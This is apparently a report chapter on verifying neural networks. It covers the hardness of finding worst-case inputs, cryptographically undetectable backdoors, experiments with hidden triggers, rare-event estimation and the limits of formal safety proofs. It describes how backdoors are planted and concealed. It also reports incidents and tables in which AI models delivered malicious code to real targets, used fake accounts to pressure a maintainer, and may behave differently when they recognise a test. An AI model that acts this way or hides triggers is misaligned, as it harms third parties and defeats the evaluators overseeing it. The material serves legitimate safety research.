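For a smooth model, Taylor's theorem gives a value for δ. If the third derivative of f in any direction is at most T throughout a ball of radius ρ, the quadratic approximation around the centre is off by at most Tρ³/6 anywhere in the ball. Doubling the radius makes this bound at least eight times as large. But T has to cover every point in the ball and account for every layer in the slice, so computing it brings back the problem of accumulating slack.

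Some approximations do come with proven error bounds. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) computes them for the sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use to interpret GPT-2. It bounds the largest error in any coordinate across rewordings of a sentence. For the autoencoder in one early layer, this error was proven to be below 1, which is about as large as the changes that rewording causes in GPT-2 itself. The bounds grow in later layers, but so do the errors that attacks actually produce, so loose proofs aren't the only cause. Training one autoencoder to make its error easy to bound cut the proven limit by about 90%.

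Even these proofs start from activations rather than text, because verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through all of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff build a separate set of activations for each layer from reworded sentences and prove the bound on that set. The bound holds for every activation in the set, but some permitted inputs may lead to activations outside it. Adding a vector found by deep causal transcoding may instead create activations that no text produces, although running the model on them does show that they cause a certain behaviour.

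## When finding the worst-case input is computationally infeasible

Tighter bounds should let verifiers handle larger networks. But for some networks, probably no method can find the worst-case input in a reasonable time, because that would mean solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

### NP-completeness

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. If the time grows like n³, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. If it grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, adding one variable doubles the time, and a problem with 300 variables would take too long to solve.

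NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. "Does some permitted input push this ReLU network's output to at least c?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof, and checking it takes one run of the network. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every question in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete question.

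A certificate of safety must prove a "no" answer, meaning that no permitted input reaches c, and such an answer has no obvious short proof. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that several versions of the safety question are co-NP-complete, which means that the opposite questions, about whether an unsafe input exists, are NP-complete. If NP and co-NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, then whatever method is used to write proofs, some safe networks have no short certificate. The exponential size of some branch-and-bound proofs is therefore not just a weakness of branch and bound.

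### Turning a formula into a network

The usual way to prove a problem NP-complete is to show that it can express another problem already known to be NP-complete. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the choice must make at least one of the three terms in each clause true.

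Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause "a or b or not c" then becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If no term is true, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. If one or more are true, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if the input satisfies the whole formula. A program that could always determine whether the network's maximum output is n could therefore solve 3-SAT.

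The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which would ruin the argument. If every variable is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every y is 1 and the output is n even for a contradictory formula. The extra condition that Katz and colleagues add to prevent this doesn't actually exclude ½, but the theorem survives because other constructions do. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the networks behind the SAT ReLU benchmark, which require

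x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

for every input x. The left-hand side equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above it, so between 0 and 1 it vanishes only at the two ends.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a version that needs no extra condition. It uses one hidden layer, with four ReLUs per clause, and its maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly

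(m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves false. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional values give no advantage. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses that use all of them. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the maximum is 7/3. A satisfiable formula with eight clauses would give 8/3.

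Restricting the network's shape doesn't help much. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Limiting the number of inputs isn't enough either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of a single input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and a narrow network extracts the digits.

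### Approximate answers

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Even an algorithm guaranteed to reach only a thousandth of the true maximum would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. Some other NP-hard problems, such as max-cut, are easy to solve approximately.

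A similar result applies to finding the smallest change that makes a classifier fail, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each pixel. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network with n neurons, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

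### Why this doesn't settle how hard trained networks are

All of these theorems show that finding the worst-case input is hard for some networks, which the proofs construct by hand. Training may rarely or never produce similar networks.

A worst-case result can be far from practice. Froese and colleagues prove that, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time, no method for finding the maximum does much better in the worst case than listing every linear region. The number of regions grows roughly like n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁵¹ regions, yet the best verifiers now answer every ACAS Xu question within two minutes.

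Finding the worst-case input can be easy even for networks that encode formulas, if the formulas are small. Plain PGD solved many of the SAT ReLU problems in the 2026 competition. NP-completeness concerns how the solving time grows with the size of the problem, and we can infer little from it about the time needed at any particular size.

Hard networks can stay hard without perfectly aligned weights, so the slight randomness of training isn't enough to rule them out. Soltanalian analyzed mathematically what happens when random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, where the original weights lie between −1 and 1. Under a standard assumption, no complete verifier runs efficiently on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian states that this doesn't mean typical trained networks are hard.

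### Triggers that nobody can find

Cryptography provides a more worrying kind of hard network, because its problems are designed to be hard in nearly every case, not just the worst one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. Without the key, nobody can tell that this is possible.

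Their most general construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the model can't find even one input where the altered model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, but would still have to forge a signature to produce the worst-case input.

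Two other constructions withstand inspection of the weights and the training data, but each covers only a particular training method, one for random Fourier features and the other for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices or finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

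A sound verifier can run out of time even on perfectly robust classifiers. Suppose a training method normally produces such classifiers, but an attacker can make undetectable copies in which every input has an adversarial example. The verifier can never certify the copies. If it certified the originals quickly, running it would distinguish them from the copies, which contradicts undetectability.

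A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), strengthens the attack by describing backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it has. This is possible only if backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same distribution of weights. An exact verifier with unlimited time would therefore find bad inputs in honest networks about as often as in backdoored ones, and the attacker's advantage is knowing which inputs are bad.

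An attacker who can influence only the labels of the training data is weaker. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) points out that the training process then has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same process. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, someone looking for an unknown trigger has no labelled examples, and the result doesn't provide a way to get them.

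### Defence without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs even if no one can see them.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of its inputs. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the results, which cancels u. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors very unlikely. An attacker who corrupts the answer for one pair x and y gains nothing, because P almost never receives that pair.

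The same idea gives provable protection for machine-learning models when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple logical functions. These assumptions are about the task, so the protection holds even if the model is malicious. But the assumptions exclude most tasks that people use large networks for.

Smoothing, which averages a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input, needs no such assumption about the task. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input.

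*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker's trigger must work on a randomly chosen input. When computing power is limited, defence can be easier than learning the function from scratch, but it is impossible for families of functions rich enough to include ones whose workings can be hidden. Large neural networks can express such functions.

### Finding the context in which a language model misbehaves

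Safety researchers call the corresponding problem for language models "eliciting bad contexts". A model behaves well in one situation but would misbehave in a related one, for example by ignoring a security flaw or inserting one into code. The task is to find a text that triggers the misbehaviour. A solution would be easy to confirm by running the model on it.

The same hardness argument applies here. A model could misbehave only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but anyone who wants to trigger the behaviour has to factor the number. So no efficient method can find the triggering prompt for every model.

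People who work on the problem reply that they don't need a method for every model. A model that learned to misbehave through ordinary training has to recognise when to do so, probably from the kind of evidence it would meet in use rather than from the solution to a hard puzzle. A search that exploits the model's internals might recover that evidence. These researchers accept that a model could recognise a bad context without being able to construct one, but they expect that solving only the other cases would remove much of the risk.

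Two difficulties remain even then. A model may decide whether to misbehave by reasoning about each situation as it comes, rather than from a stored list of occasions. Jailbreaks are the second difficulty, because if a strange enough prompt can make almost any model produce almost any output, finding a bad context is little evidence of how the model behaves of its own accord. Restricting the search to plausible text helps, but doesn't exclude jailbreaks that read like ordinary writing.

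### Sixteen secret strings

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether natural cases are easier. They trained small networks to give a high score to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and a low score to every other string, then tried to recover the secret strings from the networks.

The networks were trained in two ways. In balanced training, half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In hard-negative training, half were random strings and the other half were made by taking a secret and flipping each bit with a small probability. Most of these were near misses, which the network had to reject.

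The attacks included:

- changing one bit at a time to raise the score, from many random starts
- the same search with two-bit changes to escape local maxima
- gradient ascent followed by rounding to zeros and ones
- GCG, the gradient-guided method for text
- for the two ReLU types, reading candidate strings directly from the neurons' weights and improving them by search.

Each attack had about 2% of the computation needed to run a network on all 2²⁸ possible strings. Random guessing with that budget would find, on average, about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. The table gives the average number of secrets recovered by the best attack on each network.

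| Type of layer | Hidden layers | Balanced training | Hard-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| ReLU | 2 | 14.5 | 4.25 |
| ReLU | 3 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| Squared ReLU | 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Squared ReLU | 2 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Squared ReLU | 3 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 1 | 14.75 | 12.75 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 14.75 | 0.25 |
| Bilinear | 3 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
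| SwiGLU | 2 | 13.75 | 0.25 |
| SwiGLU | 3 | 9.5 | 0.25 |

After balanced training, the attacks recovered most of the secrets at every depth. Training with hard negatives made little difference for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or three layers recovery fell sharply, in several cases to the level of guessing. A likely reason is that balanced training doesn't penalise fairly high scores for strings that are almost right, so scores rise gradually as a string gets closer to a secret. Training on these near misses as hard negatives removes that gradual rise, so a search gets no signal of partial progress, as with the password triggers in ContextBench.

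The bilinear rows show that the type of layer helps little once a network has more than one layer. Apart from normalisation, a network with one bilinear layer computes a quadratic. Maximising a quadratic over binary strings is NP-hard in general, but the searches still recovered most of this network's secrets. With a second layer, recovery drops from 12.75 to 0.25.

Poor memorisation doesn't explain the failures. The researchers ran the networks on every possible string and counted the non-secrets that scored at least as high as the weakest secret. After hard-negative training, only the one-layer bilinear networks had any, averaging 3.75.

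That check is itself an exact method. For strings this short, trying every one finds all 16 secrets with about 50 times the attacks' budget. With 64 bits there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings, which is too many to try. But the experiment doesn't show that a complete verifier would fail on these networks, because nobody ran one. The attacks were all heuristic searches, and branch and bound can succeed where such searches fail, as it did on SoundnessBench.

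### Networks that read weights

The researchers also trained transformers to read the secrets from another network's weights. Each transformer receives one token per neuron, containing that neuron's weights, and outputs a probability for every possible string. Training one took thousands of networks with known secrets, from 7,680 for the 64-bit strings to 51,200 for the 48-bit ones. The table compares the transformers with the search that starts from strings read off the neurons, using new networks that all came from hard-negative training.

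| Strings | Hidden layers | Found in the reader's top 16 guesses | Found in its top 1,024 | Found by search from the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit | 1 | 7.17 | 10.47 | 15.74 |
| 34-bit | 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 64-bit | 3 | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.68 |

The reader beat the search only on the 64-bit networks, where the other attacks found almost nothing. It found three secrets among 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings with 1,024 guesses, far more than chance would produce, so the weights do contain usable information. But it missed most of the secrets, and just taking the signs of the first layer's weights recovered 1.51 of them. On the 34-bit networks, the reader memorised its training examples and learned almost nothing that generalised.

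Ordinary training with near misses was enough to hide these secrets, though nobody intended it, which weakens the argument that natural cases will be easy. But a list of random strings is an unusual thing to learn. Dangerous behaviour in a language model would more likely depend on meaningful features, which give a search more to follow. An auditor with the training data could also read the secrets in it, and would mainly need to know how the model behaves on inputs the data doesn't cover.

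### Estimating the probability instead

Another approach is to estimate how often a bad output occurs without finding an input that causes it. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input gives that output with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this example to argue that we can sometimes estimate the probability of an output even when we can't find an input that produces it.

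The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token sequences of a specified kind, such as Python code tokens ending with a colon, and each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running each model more than four billion times. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no input that produced the token.

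The importance-sampling methods draw inputs from a skewed distribution that makes the event more common, then correct for the skew. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the skewed distribution as under the original one, each time it produces the event counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One of these methods adapts GCG to choose the inputs. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero if the search never finds an input that produces the event.

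Activation extrapolation doesn't need a worst-case input. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and treats them as independent, so it can combine the a from one input with the b from any other. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

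Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in these tests, and both beat plain sampling. Extrapolation is still of interest because it can work when search fails. Its weak point is that it assumes independence, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for the rarest events, search-based estimates often collapsed to zero, while extrapolation tended to give values that were too high. The paper's method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates variations on them. It beat extrapolation on the one- and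 four-layer models when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on a simplified model of which activations are normal, and that model's errors carry over into the estimate.

### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a normal distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. An exact description of the distribution would be far too large, so they track the averages, the correlations between neurons, and some higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

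For networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that the advantage returns if the layers are wide enough.

The method does particularly well on rare events. In one test, the event was that a final neuron's input exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a typical error below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. Sampling with the same budget would produce such an event in about one run out of 100.

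The estimate is a smooth function of the weights, so training could reduce it directly. A developer could then make a disastrous output rarer without having seen an input that causes it, whereas adversarial training requires such an input. Wu and colleagues have trained a network on such estimates only in a very small case, where it learned to imitate another network with random weights.

The main limitation is that the guarantees apply only to random weights. Training creates structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and networks with deliberately planted behaviour are harder still. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for such networks will need information about how the weights were produced, such as a training record.

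### What an estimate gives up

An estimate that one in a billion inputs produces a bad output is useful to someone who plans to run a model a billion times on similar inputs. If the estimate is right and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%. However, none of these methods provides a proven upper limit on the probability of a bad output for a particular trained network, so the true probability could be much higher than the estimate.

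The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs, but an attacker can choose the one input that matters. For the 64-bit networks above, a random string has about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being one of the 16 secrets. A perfectly accurate estimator would return that number, and almost everyone would call the network safe, even though anyone who knows a secret can trigger the response every time.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. This would detect a model that behaves well in testing and badly afterwards, if the estimator can distinguish a tiny probability from zero. The method would also need a very strict definition of a bad output, so that harmless accidents don't dominate the estimate.

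A proven limit on the probability of a bad output can also rule out bad inputs entirely if it is low enough. Every 64-bit string has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴ under uniform sampling, so a proof that the probability of a bad output is below 2⁻⁶⁴ would show that no string causes one. In the worst case, that proof would be as hard to find as any other certificate that no bad input exists.

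## Whether exact worst cases give stronger assurance about dangerous behaviour

A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed search or a probability estimate, but it concerns only the specification that someone wrote down. To conclude from it that an AI system won't behave dangerously, we need four premises:

1. Some condition on the network's outputs captures the dangerous behaviour.
2. The permitted inputs include everything the system will meet in use.
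3. The verifier is sound and finishes.
4. What the verifier analysed is what runs.

The dangerous behaviour can't happen if all four are true. But if the proof is correct and one of the other three is false, the proof still passes every check, because checking a proof doesn't test whether the specification is right.

### Writing danger as a condition on outputs

A language model has no output that measures harm, so a specification needs a stand-in. The simplest is the score of one token. A precise proof that a model never begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" doesn't rule out a harmful reply that begins with "Certainly". A harm classifier, which is a second network that rates whole replies, covers more wordings. The proof then bounds the classifier's rating, so any harmful reply that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless counts as safe. A specification could also use a probe,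 a simple function trained to detect something like deception from a model's internal activations. A probe doesn't depend on wording, but it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples.

Proving that a model never produces a forbidden output rules out harm only if the specification forbids every harmful output. A broader specification is more likely to do this, but it can also forbid harmless outputs, so the model may violate it without doing any harm. For example, a specification that forbids every reply naming a nerve agent also forbids correct answers to some history questions.

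*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with provable safety guarantees. It warns that a proxy for harm can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimisation. Finding a worst-case input is an optimisation, so it may return a harmless text that the classifier rates as extremely harmful. Training a model until it passes the proof risks the opposite error, in which the classifier rates harmful replies as safe.

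Some harms can't be identified from a model's output text alone. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The same text could have been acceptable if the project had been part of the exercise. A specification that rules out such an attack by its consequences needs what Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, a mathematical description of what the system's outputs cause.

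The best reply is to forbid something that is easier to recognise than harm. A rule against sending anything to an address outside the exercise would have covered both the malicious code and the fake accounts. It would also block harmless messages, which matters little in a test but a great deal for a general assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that when a service has a narrow task, safety can often be defined specifically for that task.

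### Whether the permitted inputs match real use

The safeNLP benchmark shows how hard it is to describe the inputs. One of its tasks is to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, since proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. People can ask this in too many ways to list, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" The benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in their competition, has two small classifiers. Each takes as input a sentence's embedding, which is a point in a 30-dimensional space. For each question, the permitted set is a box around the embeddings of several rewordings, and the verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

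If two rewordings have the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which may match no sentence or a sentence about something else. A third rewording at (1.1, 1.1) would lie outside the box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. In 30 dimensions the box has about a billion corners, and the rewordings account for very few of them. The 662 violations that tools found in this benchmark in 2026 are therefore not a count of mishandled questions.

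*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind such boxes and measures its main trade-off. Larger regions around a sentence contain more sentences that the researchers hadn't already used, but are harder to verify. Boxes around rewordings contained more of these sentences and were easier to verify than regions of a fixed shape around single sentences. Rotating a box to fit the rewordings more tightly can help further. In the two-dimensional example, rotation shrinks the box to the line between the two points.

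Casadio and colleagues also describe a case in which a proof could guarantee the wrong answer. They had the language model Vicuna reword the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence's embedding falls inside the box, proving that the whole box gets the label "asks about identity" also proves that the classifier mislabels the sentence.

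If the box includes points that match no sentence, a true property of real sentences can become impossible to prove, but any certificate for the box still covers every real sentence in it. Leaving real sentences out of the box is more serious, because the certificate gives no information about them.

A developer can guard against omissions while the system runs by checking whether each embedding lies in a verified box. This takes only 60 comparisons, two for each coordinate. If an embedding lies in none, the chatbot can add a fixed notice that it is an AI system, so the classifier never has to be right about an input that the proof didn't cover. However, the notice would also follow many unrelated messages unless the developer verifies boxes for those too. This safeguard doesn't correct embedding errors like the Vicuna example.

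### When the worst case is always bad

A property that must hold for every text up to a language model's maximum length would cover every input the model could receive, but it would probably be false. Many models repeat a passage when prompted to, so for nearly any forbidden sentence, some prompt will make them produce it. The exact maximum of that sentence's probability would be close to 1 for both safe and dangerous models, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

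One reply is to restrict the inputs. A developer can fix the product's own instructions and vary only the part that outsiders supply, or exclude texts that already contain the forbidden sentence. Limiting the search to fluent text also removes many artificial attacks. However, the usual measure of fluency comes from another language model, so a verifier would have to analyse two networks at once, and a real attacker doesn't have to write fluently.

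We can also turn the question around and ask how unusual an input has to be before the model misbehaves. If C(t) measures how unpredictable a text t is, the problem becomes

minimise C(t) over all texts t with f(t) ≥ c,

where f(t) is the forbidden output's probability and c is a chosen threshold. Two models with the same maximum can differ greatly here, if one misbehaves on ordinary requests and the other only on gibberish. This is the text version of finding the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier.

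Another reply is to bound a narrower quantity. For a model that can make payments, it might be the probability of a payment that no user has confirmed. For an updated model, it might be

g(t) = f_new(t) − f_old(t),

the increase in the forbidden output's probability over the previous version. A prompt that makes both versions repeat the same sentence adds nothing to g, while a trigger that only the new version responds to does. A low maximum of g would show that the update introduced no large new problem, though the old version may have had plenty.

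### Whether the proof finishes

Proofs of worst-case behaviour do not finish for today's large language models. Bounds on transformers become too loose to be useful within a few layers, and finding some planted triggers would require breaking cryptography.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety. Under such a rule, an unfinished proof would delay a release but couldn't let an unsafe system through. The rule would also strongly push developers to choose specifications that are easy to prove. A better response to the difficulty of proof is to design systems that leave the critical decision to a small component.

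A verifier can also analyse each output instead of the whole model. It can prove that one program lacks a certain security flaw by analysing only that program, whereas proving that the model never writes a program with the flaw means considering every prompt. This works for outputs with a formal meaning, such as code or a control plan, but not for medical advice, which has no such meaning.

### From one network to a running system

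Most proofs about language models concern which token has the highest score, but chat systems usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their softmax probabilities. If a proof shows that a forbidden token always scores at least m below the leading token, its probability at each step is at most

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

For m = 10, this is about 0.0045%. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the forbidden token appears at least once can reach about 4%. Keeping that chance below one in a million requires an m of about 21. It is simpler to have the system discard any token that scores that far below the highest-scoring one.

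Tools are harder to handle because the model's actions affect its later inputs. A web search can return a page written by anyone, so the permitted inputs have to include whatever such a page might contain. In long tasks, the model also sometimes summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary.

A proof about a model's answers to direct questions would not cover what it does during a task, and the AISI incident suggests how much this can matter. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation, starting from the model's own summary just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task from the same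 summary, it attacked in every run. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section explicitly telling it not to.

Many steps of such an attack also look harmless on their own, because programmers open accounts and propose code changes every day. A proof by induction can cover a whole sequence of actions by a simple controller. This works because engineers can describe how each action changes a few physical quantities, but nobody has a comparable description of how a message changes the internet.

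A correct proof can reassure people who didn't produce it only if they have reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists how to give them that reason among the open problems for verified AI. A customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet, for example, can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann names cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as possible remedies that need further work.

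### Inputs nobody thought to try

Tests also need a measure of harm and realistic inputs, but they can run the complete system, including its tools. Their main weakness is that they cover too few cases to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. If the true rate were one failure per million miles, this would still happen 37% of the time. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Attackers change the conditions on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

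A certificate covers every permitted input, whether or not anyone thought of it. It also doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test. Suppose the harmful part of a model's behaviour is

f = ReLU(h − t),

where h measures how strongly a situation invites harm and t how much it looks like a test, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If every test has t = 1, then f is zero in all of them, however many the testers run. The exact maximum over all combinations is 1, at h = 1 and t = 0. A verifier can find it without a convincing imitation of real use, because it works from the formula. But if the permitted set contains only situations that resemble the tests, say those with t of at least 0.9, the certified maximum is 0.1. A proof avoids the problem only if its permitted inputs go beyond what the testers could stage.

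Recent evidence suggests the problem is real. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. They also recorded how often the models' reasoning included the correct statement that their tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
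|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The newer Anthropic models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (their tendency to act as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

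Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic re-created a similar incident of its own, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may likewise be higher than it would be against real targets. In a separate evaluation of whether models sabotage safety research, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

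No verifier can handle models of this size, so the advantage of certificates is still theoretical for them. Tests did reveal Mythos 5's behaviour, and an observed attack needs no proof. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. Such descriptions can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated. Test recognition weakens clean results the most, and developers need those results to argue that a model is safe.

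### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what AI systems do in the world. Their scheme combines a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Gradient attacks can reach level 7 if the search would eventually cover every input. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

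Advocates of exact guarantees compare current AI to bridges in the 1870s. About 25% of those bridges collapsed within the decade, before better theory reduced the rate to below 0.4%. Critics reply that structural engineers use their models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, not to prove that it will stand. They also point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the design of its landing computer, but this gave no guarantee about the landing itself.

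The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Among other applications, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify that any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. That would require predicting what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body. Critics note that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the progress required to a thousand years of microbiology.

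Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guaranteed minimum falls quickly as steps are added. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is only 37% after 1,000 steps. They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one course of events that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators can challenge them.

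Events since 2024 have helped both sides. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, initially led by Dalrymple, that is based on these ideas. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, Dalrymple explains that it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they seemed likely to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a method that extracts the algorithm a small network has learned for addition, writes it as ordinary code, and proves the code correct for all numbers.

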